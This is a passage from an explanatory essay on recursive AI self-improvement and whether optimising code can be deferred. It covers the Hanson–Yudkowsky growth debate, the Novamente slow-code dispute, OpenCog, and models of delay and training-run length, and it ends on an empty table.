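The time fractions mean that any hour the AI spends making its code faster is unavailable for becoming more intelligent. Optimisation is therefore worthwhile only if the higher *O* raises C by enough to make up for the lost time.

Yudkowsky answered "Exactly", apart from a quibble about notation. He assumed that *A* would be zero until very late, since an early AI could not do chip research, so *P* would stay constant. The AI would raise *I* until it got stuck, then do the same with *O*, and keep alternating. If it got stuck on both at once, it would have bottlenecked.

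He also defined the total gain as the sum of a series of gains in intelligence. With *P* and *O* fixed, the first gain is C(*P*, *O*, *I*), the second is the value of C at the new, higher *I*, and so on. He expected the sum to be finite. A small sum would be a bottleneck and a large one a breakthrough. The sum determines only how far the AI gets, so a thousandfold gain could take a week or a thousand years, depending on how long each step takes.

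To support his claim about speed, Yudkowsky made a general claim about equations of the form dy/dt = f(y), in which the rate of growth depends on the level already reached. He wrote that for any reasonable function f, the curve is "either flat or sharp". This is mathematically wrong. If f is constant, the curve is a straight line. If growth is always 2% a year, the quantity doubles about every 35 years, which is neither flat nor sharp.

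When people of constant intelligence develop technology, Yudkowsky argued, its level y grows at a rate proportional to itself, dy/dt = y, which is exponential growth. If intelligence rises along with technology, he thought dy/dt = e^y was more realistic, and under that equation y reaches infinity in a finite time. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had given no reason to prefer the second equation, and that with realistic constants substantial growth might still take centuries. For instance, if dy/dt = *a* · e^y and *y* starts at zero, *y* reaches infinity after a time of 1/*a*, which is one year if *a* is 1 per year and 300 years if *a* is 1/300 per year.

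Within hours Yudkowsky agreed that the equation was worthless as an argument. He had already given up a similar argument based on Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer performance. He did not think any simple equation for growth rates had real value, and wanted to return to the feedback between optimisation and intelligence. Hanson replied the next day that many systems have feedback and very few explode. Yudkowsky had to show why an AI would be one of the few, using an argument about rates of change.

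### Easy improvements first

Hanson next asked why it was more realistic for C, the function for growth in intelligence, to be strongly convex. If C is convex, each extra unit of intelligence adds more to the growth rate than the one before, so growth is faster than exponential, whereas if C is concave, each unit adds less and growth is slower than exponential. Even with a convex C, growth may be very slow for a long time.

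Yudkowsky answered that an AI cannot use the same optimisation trick repeatedly, as in the old joke about compressing all of Usenet, the Internet's early discussion boards, into a single byte. He argued that after a small improvement, the next attempt will likely yield nothing, but a big improvement frees enough computing power for the AI to redesign itself, as when a program goes from version 1.1 to 2.0. The redesign then leads to another big improvement. Either these large steps continue to superintelligence or the AI gets stuck.

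He recognised that a slow AI could take a long time over each step. But computers and brains run at such different speeds that he thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the process looked gradual to people, rather than "flat or vertical". In a later message he gave the alternatives as a few hours or several centuries.

It would be only a modest coincidence for an AI to develop at a human pace. If the time it takes is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between three hours and 300 years, there is about a 43% chance that it takes between a month and 30 years, which people would experience as gradual. With a range from one second to a million years, the chance is still about 19%. Yudkowsky also noted that programmers might be able to work only on AIs that change at a human pace, which would make gradual progress more likely.

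Hanson replied with a simple model in which an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself. Each idea either fails or makes the AI 10% better. As the AI improves, it can carry out any given idea faster, and perhaps judge it faster. But it starts with the easiest and most promising ideas, so later it has to go through more ideas to find one that works, and each takes more effort to implement. Hanson asked, "So why should AI abilities get better faster than the problems get harder?" He added that abilities had not improved faster than the problems got harder in comparable cases, such as improving computer hardware.

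Yudkowsky welcomed this as the kind of argument he had wanted to hear. He accepted that an AI with a fixed level of intelligence would progress quickly at first and slowly later, and that running an optimising compiler on itself "doesn't go to infinity". In his words, "optimization is useless, except insofar as it frees up power for more intelligence". He thought the important thing was the series of levels the AI would pass through, and that the key steps would probably be changes of architecture.

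He compared the AI to a climber on a ladder whose arms grow longer with each rung. If they always grow enough to reach the next rung, the climber gets to the top. If one rung is out of reach, more time does little good, because a climber that fails on the fourth attempt will almost certainly fail on the sixteenth. It stays stuck until a human gives it a boost.

Yudkowsky used a similar idea to explain why human progress looks smoother. A society contains people of widely varying ability, and when a field gets stuck, a genius eventually comes along. He asked readers to imagine physicists who all had the same brainpower. None of them would discover Newton's theory of gravity until all of them were as smart as Newton, and physics would then stall until all of them were as smart as Einstein. In his view, a single AI would advance in similar spurts.

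Hanson thought his model also covered changes of architecture, because programmers have a list of those too and try the best ones first. Yudkowsky said he meant the levels that the AI pushes itself through, not the versions its programmers try. Each time the AI's intelligence jumps, he argued, it can draw up a new list of ideas. If it can't, the jump was too small and the AI has hit a bottleneck.

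By 28 September Hanson felt that they were repeating themselves. He granted that a smarter AI would add ideas to its list and rank them better. But he wrote that people and societies do the same as they learn, and that this had rarely led to growth faster than exponential, although the "potential" was always there. He asked whether anyone had an argument that AI would be different.

### The disagreement as a single number

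The disagreement is easier to see with the growth equation dI/dt = *c* · *I*^*p*, a special case of Hanson's third function that holds power and optimisation constant and absorbs the share of time into *c*. C is concave when the feedback exponent *p* is between 0 and 1, a straight line when *p* is 1, and convex when *p* is above 1.

Suppose that ability starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year, so that *c* = 0.1. Solving the equation gives

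- for *p* = ½, *I* = (1 + *ct*/2)²
- for *p* = 1, *I* = e^(*ct*)
- for *p* = 2, *I* = 1/(1 − *ct*)

| Ability compared with the start | Years if *p* = ½ | Years if *p* = 1 | Years if *p* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 8.3 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 4 times | 20 | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| 16 times | 60 | 27.7 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 times | 612 | 69 | 9.99 |

With *p* = 2, the ability modeled by the equation reaches infinity after ten years. For much of that time the curves are hard to tell apart. After two years, ability is 1.21, 1.22 or 1.25 times its starting level, depending on the curve, so an observer would need very precise measurements to know which one the system was following.

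We can derive a value of *p* from Hanson's list of ideas if we also assume that the AI works at a speed proportional to its ability *I*, and that the work needed for each successful idea grows as *I*^*q*. Successes then arrive at a rate proportional to *I*^(1 − *q*). Each success adds 10% to the AI's ability, a gain proportional to *I*. Multiplying the rate by the gain makes dI/dt proportional to *I*^(2 − *q*), so *p* = 2 − *q*.

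If ideas never get harder, *q* is 0 and *p* is 2. If the work per success doubles whenever ability doubles, *q* is 1 and growth is exponential. If the work rises 2.8 times with each doubling, *q* is 1.5 and *p* is only ½. Hanson was asking why anyone should expect *q* to be below 1. Yudkowsky answered that a smarter AI draws up a better list. That is a reason *q* might be low, but it doesn't establish a value, and neither man estimated *q* from data.

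The equation leaves out the levels at which Yudkowsky expected an AI to stop completely or to jump. When *c* is above zero, growth never stops, whatever the value of *p*. Earlier in September he had used dy/dt = P(y), where P stands for progress, to show how self-improvement differs from evolution. He immediately added that he would bet all his worldly possessions that the AI would not follow this equation.

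By the end of the exchange, both men agreed that easy improvements run out at any fixed level of intelligence. Yudkowsky had also accepted that optimisation alone does not produce a runaway. That weakens any version of the deferral argument in which the system only makes itself faster. He still had to assume that an AI could learn to redesign itself, and that each redesign would lead to the next quickly enough.

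A slow start is also riskier on the ladder than on a smooth curve, where a system that begins with less ability grows more slowly at first but still catches up. On the ladder, inefficient code may leave the AI without enough intelligence, on the hardware it has, to reach the next rung. It would then never do the optimising that its designers left to it.

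## 2002: a dispute over accepting slow code at the start

In February 2002, members of SL4, a mailing list about the singularity, argued over whether it was acceptable for a self-improving system to start with slow code. The system was Novamente, a project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He wanted Novamente to modify programs in a slow language of its own, and thought this was worth the loss of speed. Eugene Leitl objected that a system needs more computing power while it is bootstrapping. Samantha Atkins answered that the team could remove part of the slowdown later.

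Goertzel had already tried to build a general AI, Webmind, with a team of up to 45 people. The company behind it closed in April 2001 for financial reasons. Novamente had eight people, who split their time between AI research and data-mining products. In a recruiting message the day after the exchange, *New Novamente team members sought* (Goertzel, 2002), he wrote that the finished system would be "a seed AI capable of initiating a hard takeoff", meaning a very sudden one. The team had implemented about a fifth of it. He thought the rest would take three to five years, or one to two with five to ten more excellent people.

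### A hundred times slower, then ten

The team was writing Novamente in C++ and C, which compile to fast machine code. But Novamente would control its own thinking with schemas, small programs written in a high-level language called Sasha. One schema might guide its reasoning about conversations, for example, and another its reasoning about genetic data. In the first experiments, Novamente would modify its schemas but not its C++ code.

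Goertzel expected a schema to run about a hundred times slower than a similar C++ program at first, because the first version would lack sophisticated optimisation. The team had a fairly detailed design for a second version, which he believed would be only ten times slower. They were recruiting someone to implement Sasha, which so far existed only as a design.

The slowdown would affect only part of the system, because Goertzel did not intend to write Novamente itself in Sasha for at least a few years. If schemas written in C++ took up a tenth of the running time, the whole system would take 1.9 times as long to run with schemas ten times slower, and 10.9 times as long with schemas a hundred times slower.

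Goertzel accepted slower code to make complexity easier to manage. Leitl had argued that one person can build a system of only limited complexity, and that a team's limit is not much higher. He predicted that engineers who wrote an AI by hand, rather than using evolutionary or other random methods, would fall short, and he saw little reason to expect them to succeed more than Lenat had. Goertzel replied that Novamente was confronting the problem. He thought that letting it modify schemas instead of C++ made the complexity more manageable, which was "more than worth an order of magnitude slowdown".

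Leitl answered, "Bootstrap requires *more* resources, not less of it." He thought it was wrong to be nonchalant about losing touch with the hardware at that stage. But he called the self-modification a "genuinely interesting experiment" and asked Goertzel to report how well it did.

Atkins sided with Goertzel, arguing that a good architect can divide a complex system into parts that people can understand, and that the slowdown could be "factored out at least in part" later. He thought that most software could become ten times better, in speed or otherwise, without much specialised knowledge. People often leave software alone because a change might break something, and it is hard to prove that nothing broke. An automatic optimiser has the same problem. It has to preserve whatever matters about a program, and Atkins did not know how programmers would mark what matters.

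### Who would recover the speed

Goertzel planned to reduce the slowdown from a hundredfold to tenfold by having people design better optimisation procedures and build them into Novamente. He offered no plan for recovering the remaining factor of ten, which came from using code that the system could change. Atkins counted on an automatic tool to turn clear programs into fast ones, as a compiler does. Leitl did not want to put off optimisation at all. The deferral argument requires Novamente to recover the lost speed by redesigning itself, and none of the three relied on that.

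Goertzel did expect Novamente to redesign itself eventually, but in order to become more intelligent. In *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (Goertzel, 2002), written the following month, he divided a computer system into levels. From bottom to top, these were the hardware, the operating system, the programming language, the AI program, and the easily changed parts of that program, which include schemas. He argued that a system that never changes its basic components will reach a ceiling, and that self-modification would become "truly overpowering" once Novamente could rewrite its own source code.

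Christian Szegedy of the University of Bonn, replying to Goertzel in the thread that Atkins joined, doubted that such levels differ in principle, because almost any reasonably rich system can compute whatever another can. That leaves only differences in efficiency. To prove one, Goertzel would have to choose a set of tasks and a measure of performance, then show that one system cannot do the tasks as fast as the other. Szegedy thought such a proof was close to impossible for most tasks. If he was right, working in Sasha would not limit what Novamente could eventually become, but the slowdown might still limit what it could do in a reasonable time.

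### Slow code and blind search

Leitl's objection is strongest if a system finds improvements by trying large numbers of programs. Goertzel considered doing this with genetic programming, which breeds and tests populations of programs. He wrote in March that it took days on moderately complex problems, and that for steering a real system towards complex goals "millennia might be an optimistic estimate". If running candidate programs takes up nearly all of the time, a search that takes two days in C++ would take 20 days with a tenfold slowdown and 200 days with a hundredfold one.

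But when the number of candidates grows exponentially, speed also helps very little. Suppose a program consists of a series of yes-or-no choices and the system tries every combination. Each extra choice doubles the work. In the same amount of time, a system that runs ten times faster can search programs only about three choices longer, and one that runs a hundred times faster can search programs fewer than seven choices longer. If a useful program took ten fewer choices to write in Sasha than in C++, the search would be about a thousand times shorter, which would far outweigh the slowdown.

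Whether Goertzel's trade was worthwhile therefore depends on how much easier good programs are to find in the slow language. Neither he nor Leitl had any measurements of that.

### Yudkowsky's stages of self-improvement

Yudkowsky also took part in the SL4 discussion. In 2000 he had argued that a human-level AI could do a lot of good even if it ran a million times slower than a person. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) deals with the harder case of an AI that starts out weak. It appeared in 2007 in a book that Goertzel co-edited.

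Yudkowsky described a "chicken-and-egg limit" on using an AI's intelligence to help build the AI. The AI has no general intelligence to contribute until its parts work together, and even then it will be weak at first. A weak AI can understand only small parts of itself, so he expected it to begin by improving small components, using clear performance measures that its programmers supplied.

Yudkowsky also distinguished weak self-improvement from strong. Human knowledge improves weakly, because new knowledge makes it easier to acquire more but the brains doing the work stay the same. In strong self-improvement, the improver gets better too. Human knowledge has grown roughly exponentially, but he warned against expecting the same curve from an AI. People started with powerful brains, whereas an AI would start as a very weak improver, so its progress could be slower than exponential early on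 and faster than exponential later.

He set out several scales for tracking this progress, each divided into what he called epochs. Three of them have four epochs each.

| Epoch | What the AI can do with code | How it improves itself | How the work divides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rewrite code without changing the algorithm | Applies fixed routines until they find nothing more | The AI helps no more than an ordinary optimising compiler |
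| 2 | Replace one algorithm with another that serves the same simple purpose | Searches for improvements, with exponentially more computing for steady gains | The AI improves a few components but does not noticeably speed up the project |
| 3 | Invent and test algorithms, though not necessarily good ones | Usually has many small improvements in view, but needs its programmers to open up new kinds | The AI does a significant share, but its programmers' creativity drives progress |
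| 4 | Invent a process that adds to intelligence and fit it into the whole system | Sometimes becomes clever enough to see new kinds of improvement | Both make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time |

An AI can be further along on one of the three scales than on another. A compiler is in the first epoch on all of them, and Yudkowsky did not count what it does as self-improvement, no matter how many speed-ups it finds.

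Open-ended self-improvement comes after everything in the table. In it, the AI can always reach, without help from programmers, the next rung of the ladder Yudkowsky described in 1998. He wrote that nobody had any idea where this stage would begin or how fast progress would be after that.

How much slow code matters depends on the AI's stage of development. Running ten times slower does little to limit how far an AI can improve itself by blind search, because each further gain takes exponentially more searching anyway. At the stage in the last row, speed can decide whether the AI or its programmers lead. Yudkowsky allowed that the programmers might stay ahead only because there were more of them or because the AI was slow. The AI could then be as good as its programmers at every individual improvement and still depend on them for most of its progress.

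He concluded that recursive self-improvement was "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". The builders of a seed AI first have to solve most of the problem of general intelligence. This limits the deferral argument to systems that already have some intelligence. Until a system reaches that point, the programmers make nearly all the improvements, and slow code makes each one take longer to test.

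Yudkowsky thought an AI could beat people at programming before it matched them in general. Compilers already produce better machine code than most people would, partly because they can do far more tedious work than a person would. An AI could have the same advantage in larger design questions. Some slowness would not remove this advantage. A processor that takes a billion steps a second still takes ten million after a hundredfold slowdown, while a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second. But a brain has a vast number of neurons working at once, and a program that had to imitate them would lose much of that speed advantage.

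### What became of Novamente

Sasha was never tested in the form Goertzel had described. In their chapter on Novamente in *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) reported that the team had designed the language but not implemented it. They planned to represent schemas as graphs in the system's network of knowledge.

Novamente was meant to find new schemas with an evolutionary method that also learned what successful programs had in common. Goertzel and Pennachin called this method perhaps the most difficult part of the system. They had partly implemented it and tried limited versions on mathematical problems. They expected it to work only for small programs, which the system would have to combine into larger ones. Meanwhile, the version of Novamente that analysed genetic data for paying customers used control schemas built for that purpose. They wrote that a system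 run this way would come nowhere near its full general intelligence.

The software did get much faster, but people made the improvements. Webmind had made every node in its network of knowledge a separate software agent, so even a moderately sized installation had millions of agents. For Novamente, the developers stored the nodes as data and had a few hundred agents take turns working on them. According to Goertzel and Pennachin, the change made the system about a thousand times faster and cut its memory use by a factor of a hundred. They credited the new architecture, though the team had also moved from Java to C++.

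This is good evidence that a project can recover from very inefficient code, but it is weak support for the deferral argument, because the developers recovered the speed by starting again. Goertzel had hoped Webmind would be able to rewrite its own source code within a couple of years of its first complete version. He later said on the podcast *The Jim Rutt Show* that its architecture had been hard to run efficiently on the computers of the time.

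Goertzel and Pennachin still saw no basic reason why an AI could not study its source code and make itself smarter. They found an "appealing exponential logic" in recursive self-improvement, but they thought it was some way off and warned of obstacles nobody could yet foresee.

### OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel's group later released parts of Novamente as open-source software under the name OpenCog. Nine years after the SL4 exchange, OpenCog's schemas were written in a language called Combo. Goertzel (2011), in *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, wrote that Combo programs ran "significantly slower" than C++ or Python ones. In 2002 he had accepted slow code in return for keeping the complexity manageable, but Combo programs were also hard for OpenCog's developers to write and debug, because the language lacked good programming tools.

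OpenCog's learning could not change its C++ or Python code. The plan was for the system to load this code into its store of knowledge, reason about it, write a modified version and recompile itself. Goertzel called this a "nice software engineering advance" but no longer thought the language made a fundamental difference. For OpenCog, improving its own method of reasoning would be essentially the same task whether that method was a schema or a piece of C++.

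He proposed measuring self-programming by degree instead:

self-programming = amount of learning about a feature × how critical that feature is to intelligence

A feature is critical if changes in it help to predict changes in the system's intelligence. Learning a better way to decide which facts to reason about would score higher than learning a new fact about geography. By this measure, a system could do a lot of self-programming without changing its source code. But it could not speed up the engine that runs its schemas, and much of the slowdown would remain until people removed it.

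In *automated code generation* (2017), a thread on OpenCog's discussion group, a member asked about getting the system to write source code from a description in ordinary language. Goertzel replied that OpenCog's reasoning engine could do this sort of thing "in principle", then turned to the problem of making it run quickly and at scale. He did not report in any of these accounts that the system had rewritten its own engine, for speed or any other reason.

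That doesn't settle the argument with Leitl. The team was small, had little money and spent part of its time on commercial work, and nobody built a version in fast code for comparison. A faster Novamente might have stalled just as early if the main obstacle was learning useful schemas beyond a modest size.

The choice of language came up again when the developers redesigned OpenCog as a new system, Hyperon. Using a single language would be consistent, but either very inefficient or awkward. Using several would let each part of the system have a suitable language, but the parts would then have to be joined together. The developers created a language called MeTTa, whose programs are kept in the same store as the system's knowledge, so a program can inspect and rewrite itself or other programs. Hyperon therefore has the kind of modifiable code that Goertzel had wanted from Sasha. To make it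 run faster, programmers have written new engines for MeTTa by hand, including one called MORK in the compiled language Rust.

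## What a slow start costs: the arithmetic of deferring optimisation

Goertzel, Leitl and Atkins argued about slow code in 2002 but did not calculate how much delay it would cause. The delay depends mainly on how much work the system has to do while it is still slow, as a simple model with invented figures shows.

### A fixed amount of work before the handover

Suppose a team has a slow but working program. At full speed, it would have to run for *W* months to reach the handover, the point at which it could redesign itself well enough to remove its own inefficiencies. The team can start the program as it is, or first spend *T* months optimising it by hand, which makes it *k* times faster.

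The slow version reaches the handover after *kW* months. Hand-optimised code may be harder for a program to change, as Lenat and colleagues warned in 1979, so suppose this makes the optimised version's work take *m* times as long. It reaches the handover after *T* + *mW* months. Deferring the optimisation therefore saves time if

kW < T + mW

and, provided *k* is greater than *m*, the two plans tie when

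W = T/(k − m)

Suppose optimising takes a year and makes the code ten times faster, a factor chosen to match the tenfold slowdown Goertzel was willing to accept in Novamente's schemas. If the optimised code is no harder to change (*m* = 1), the plans take the same time when *W* is 12/9, or 1.33 months. If changes take three times as long (*m* = 3), they take the same time when *W* is 12/7, or 1.71 months.

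| *W* (months) | Start slow | Optimise first, *m* = 1 | Optimise first, *m* = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| 6 | 60 | 18 | 30 |

Deferring is better at *W* = 1 and worse at *W* = 2. Between those values, the better choice can depend on how much harder the optimised code is to change. If *m* is as large as *k*, optimising gains nothing before the handover, so the team should always defer.

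Deferring optimisation can save at most the 12 months that optimising takes, but it can lose any amount, such as 42 months when *W* is 6 and *m* is 1. This matters when a team is unsure of *W*. If *W* is equally likely to be half a month or four months, starting slow takes 22.5 months on average and optimising first takes 14.25.

Nobody has a good way to estimate *W* for a program that has never redesigned itself. EURISKO used 1,300 hours of computing, or nearly 1.8 months, to design its first Traveller fleet, even with Lenat's regular help. That time exceeds both break-even points, although designing a fleet was a much smaller job than learning to redesign itself. A version ten times slower would have needed about a year and a half.

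A slow system may also never reach the handover. If the team in the example has money for 18 months and *W* is 2, the optimised version reaches it in month 14 (with *m* = 1), but the slow version would not reach it until month 20. Extra money would not help if the slow version needed more memory than the computer had, or if it were too limited to reach the next rung of the ladder Yudkowsky described in 1998. In those cases *kW* does not apply, because no amount of running time is enough.

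A team with enough people can run the slow version while writing the fast one. In 12 months the slow version does 1.2 months' worth of full-speed work. If *m* is 1 and the team can transfer that progress to the fast version, a system with *W* = 2 reaches the handover after 12.8 months instead of 14. With *W* = 1, the slow version reaches the handover by itself after 10 months. This plan is never slower than the other two, but it fails if the fast version cannot use what the slow one has learned.

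### When ability speeds its own growth

A real system might improve itself a little from the beginning instead of waiting for a handover. The growth equation from the 1998 debate, dI/dt = *c* · *I*^*p*, describes this case. If ability is proportional to speed, a version that runs ten times slower starts with an ability of 0.1, compared with 1 for the optimised version. The economists' models of AI research make the same assumption, treating AI labour as proportional to software efficiency. For a single program, a tenfold slowdown could reduce ability by more than a factor of ten, or by less.

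The slow version's delay is the time it takes to climb from 0.1 to 1. Each small gain d*I* takes a time of d*I* divided by the growth rate. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds up these times to find how long any such system takes to reach a given level. Here the sum is

delay = ∫ dI/(c · I^p), from I = 0.1 to I = 1

which works out as

- (10^(*p* − 1) − 1)/(*c*(*p* − 1)) if *p* is not 1
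- ln 10/*c*, or about 2.30/*c*, if *p* is 1

After the slow version reaches 1, it follows the same curve the optimised version followed earlier, so it reaches every later level with the same delay.

| *p* | Delay (in units of 1/*c*) | Slow version's ability when the optimised one reaches 10 | Initial monthly growth above which deferring beats a year of optimising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 6.1 | 11% |
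| 1 | 2.30 | 1 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 4.32 | 0.16 | 36% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.11 | 75% |

The constant *c* is the optimised version's initial growth rate. If this rate is 10% a month, one unit of time is ten months, and the delays range from 14 months at *p* = 0.5 to seven and a half years at *p* = 2.

Stronger feedback lengthens the delay caused by a slow start, which is a problem for the deferral argument because it relies on strong feedback to make up for that start. A high exponent makes growth very fast when ability is high but very slow when it is low. At *p* = 2, a system with a tenth of the ability grows at a hundredth of the speed.

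The last column of the table compares the delay with a year of hand-optimising that raises the starting level tenfold. A team that gets a tenfold improvement in a year improves the program at a continuous rate of about 19% a month. The easiest case to interpret is *p* = 1, where the program improves itself at the rate *c*, whatever its level, and whichever is faster should do the job. With stronger feedback, the program has to be much better at improving itself before the team can leave the job to it, because it will do most of the work while it is weak.

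These comparisons hold the optimised version's growth rate fixed, but a team may know only how fast its slow version is improving now. For a given current percentage growth rate, a higher *p* means that the slow version will recover sooner, because its growth will speed up more along the way. However, the optimised version would have grown even faster. When *p* is above 1, starting ten times lower multiplies the time the equation takes to reach infinity by 10^(*p* − 1), whatever the value of *c*. It takes 3.2 times as long at *p* = 1.5 and ten times as long at *p* = 2.

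*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more moderate exponent, *p* = 1.39, based on another group's central estimates. It assumes an initial growth rate that would double ability in 4.5 months if it stayed constant. In its equation, ability then reaches infinity after 16.65 months, a figure meant as an illustration, not a forecast. If initial ability were ten times lower, this would take about 41 months, about two years longer.

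### Rivals, luck and minimum delays

A two-year delay matters more if a rival is on time. At *p* = 0.5 the slow version gradually closes the relative gap, and has 61% of its rival's ability by the time the rival reaches 10. At *p* = 1 it stays at a tenth of its rival's ability. At *p* = 2 it has grown only from 0.1 to 0.11 when the rival reaches 10, so the rival is about 90 times as capable.

Ord likewise expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and one a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. RAND modelled competing blocs of countries and found that the gap between them becomes permanent under some conditions and closes under others.

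The equation treats the two systems as separate, so the slower one has to make every improvement itself. Parker Whitfill questions this for language models. If OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8, a competitor might use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and save the cost of the earlier models. That competitor would lose much less by starting slowly, but only if the leader sold access to its best model and couldn't stop competitors from using it to train their own.

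Luck can also change which system finishes first. Li and colleagues replace smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random, more often as ability rises. If every improvement doubles ability, the time to reach infinite ability averages 19 months, and nine times out of ten it falls between 9.7 and 31.9 months. In their model, starting ten times lower multiplies these times by about 2.45, giving a range of roughly 24 to 78 months. The ranges overlap, so the slow system occasionally finishes first. Much of its delay comes from its first doubling, which takes 11 months on average instead of 4.5.

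In practice, every improvement takes some time to put into use, for instance because developers have to train a new model. Li and colleagues prove that in their model any fixed delay, however short, prevents ability from becoming infinite in a finite time. The leader therefore cannot get infinitely far ahead, but it can still pull away very quickly. A minimum time per round of improvement also limits how quickly a slow starter can recover. If each round takes three months and makes the system 30% better, making up a tenfold gap takes nine rounds, or 27 months.

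### Waiting for faster computers

Waiting to buy a computer is another way to accept a delay in return for speed. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates when the wait is worthwhile for a scientist with a fixed budget and a long calculation to run. It assumes that the computing power the budget can buy doubles every 18 months.

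A job that would take *N* months on today's computer takes *N* · 2^(−*s*/18) months on one bought *s* months from now. It is therefore finished after

s + N · 2^(−s/18)

months. Each month of waiting shortens the calculation by just under 4%. That saves more than a month only if the calculation would take more than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. The scientist should start a shorter job immediately. With a longer one, the best plan is to wait until it would take 26 months on a new computer, which happens after

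s = 26 · ln(N/26)

months. For a job of 41.2 months, this means waiting a year. The job then finishes after 38 months, about three months earlier than if the scientist had begun at once. Waiting too long wastes the advantage. With a 40-month job, Gottbrath and colleagues point out, you could spend two years at the beach, buy a new computer, and finish no later than someone who had started on the first day.

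Some scientists adopted this as a working rule. *Computational Asteroseismology*, on methods for studying the interiors of stars, repeats the advice not to attempt any calculation that would take more than 26 months with current technology. It also reports that processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since the team finished its parallel computer. *Simulations* (2012) gives the same calculation in years, and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail.

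At the pace Gottbrath and colleagues assumed, hardware takes five years to become ten times faster. The hand-optimisers in the earlier example took one year, so waiting for hardware would be a poor substitute for their work.

Unlike hardware, which improves whether or not the scientist has started the job, a self-improving program gets better only by running. Leaving it switched off delays that improvement, which the 1999 formula doesn't take into account. The formula also assumes a single hardware purchase. In 2000, Yudkowsky suggested starting on slow hardware and moving the program to next year's computers, which avoids having to choose between starting now and waiting if the project can afford both purchases.

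### The longest training run

Developers of large AI models face a similar choice. They can start training now, or wait for better chips and algorithms and train for less time. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) analysed the case of a developer with a fixed budget who wants to do as much training as possible by a deadline.

If chips improve at a rate *g* and the run lasts *L* years, the total computing is proportional to chip quality multiplied by *L*. Waiting slightly longer raises quality by a proportion *g* per year of waiting and reduces the time left by a proportion 1/*L*. The two balance when

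L = 1/g

Gottbrath and colleagues looked for the earliest finish for a job of fixed size, while Sevilla and colleagues looked for the largest job that could be finished by a fixed date. With an 18-month doubling time, both calculations give 26 months. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the computing chips provide per dollar was doubling more slowly, every 2.46 years, so a run should last no more than about 3.6 years. They then added to the calculation other things that improve while a developer waits.

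| What improves | Can the developer add new chips during the run? | Longest worthwhile run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | No | 6.5 months |
| Chips and budget | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | Yes | 10.2 months |

Sevilla and colleagues thought these figures were probably too high, because uncertainty about future progress makes a developer less willing to commit to a long run. Renting chips also favours shorter runs, because a developer can rent a huge number of them just before the deadline.

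The last two rows are the most relevant to self-modifying AI. A growing budget is a strong reason to wait, but only if the developer has to spend all the money at the start. If the developer can add chips during the run, a growing budget is no longer a reason to wait, and the limit returns to 3.6 years. Epoch AI, the research group that published the analysis, added the last row in May 2026. In that row, better algorithms still shorten the run because the model assumes that the developer fixes the training method at the start.

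A system that could replace its own training method partway through, without losing what it had learned, would remove that reason too. This is the best support for the deferral argument in these calculations. Delaying a project to optimise a part is not worthwhile if the system or its developers can easily replace that part later. But the argument covers only replaceable parts, and a deep inefficiency in the architecture may not be easy to fix later.

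Epoch AI has since updated the calculation for chips and algorithms. It estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, while computing per dollar rises 1.35 times. This reduces the longest worthwhile training run from 1.2 years to 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and at that rate would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Algorithmic progress affects the limit more than hardware progress does. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of it. The highest, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is about four times a year, which would shorten the limit to about seven months.

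Developers don't appear to plan in this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests the 2022 model against 95 training runs. The longest lasted six months, which exceeded only the tightest of the model's limits, by then 5.4 months. But the average run used chips that were 2.54 years out of date and gave about half as much computing per dollar as the best available. The model also predicts a trade-off between long runs and good chips, but there was none. New chips come out only every year or two, so a short delay often brings no improvement, and developers can keep using old chips for other work.

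A researcher at Epoch replied that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the disadvantages of releasing a model late, but still expected a limit of roughly a year to hold. The calculation is therefore more useful as an upper bound than as a description of how developers decide.

### Dates and hours

The waiting rule's answer depends on whether a project is short of time or labour. *You should delay engineering heavy research* applies the rule to AI safety research. Its author suggests assuming that AI will halve coding time each year, and asking why each large project should happen now rather than in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time.

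If the aim is to finish early, waiting is bad advice for most projects. With a halving time of 12 months, the formula implies that any project shorter than 12/ln 2, or 17.3 months, finishes soonest if it starts at once. A six-month project delayed by two years takes six weeks, but finishes more than 19 months later than if it had started immediately. The delay saves four and a half months of labour, which the researcher can spend on something else. The author judged that half of the papers he had worked on in 2024 were mistimed, but allowed that working on them had made him a better researcher.

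One reader replied that the rule is no reason to postpone work on AI itself, just as engineers planning an interstellar voyage should delay the launch but keep designing better engines. Optimising a self-improving system by hand is like designing the engine, because the speed-up will not arrive unless people or the system produce it.

### How much to optimise by hand

A team does not have to choose between a full year of optimising and none. Suppose each month of work speeds the program up by the same percentage, and that 12 months would still give a factor of ten. If the team optimises for *x* months, and this doesn't make the code harder to change, the program reaches the handover after

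x + 10W · 10^(−x/12)

months. This has the same form as the formula for waiting for a faster computer, with the team's work in place of Moore's law. The team should stop when the run still ahead would take 12/ln 10, or 5.2 months.

| *W* (months) | Months of optimising | Total with this plan | Total with none | Total with 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
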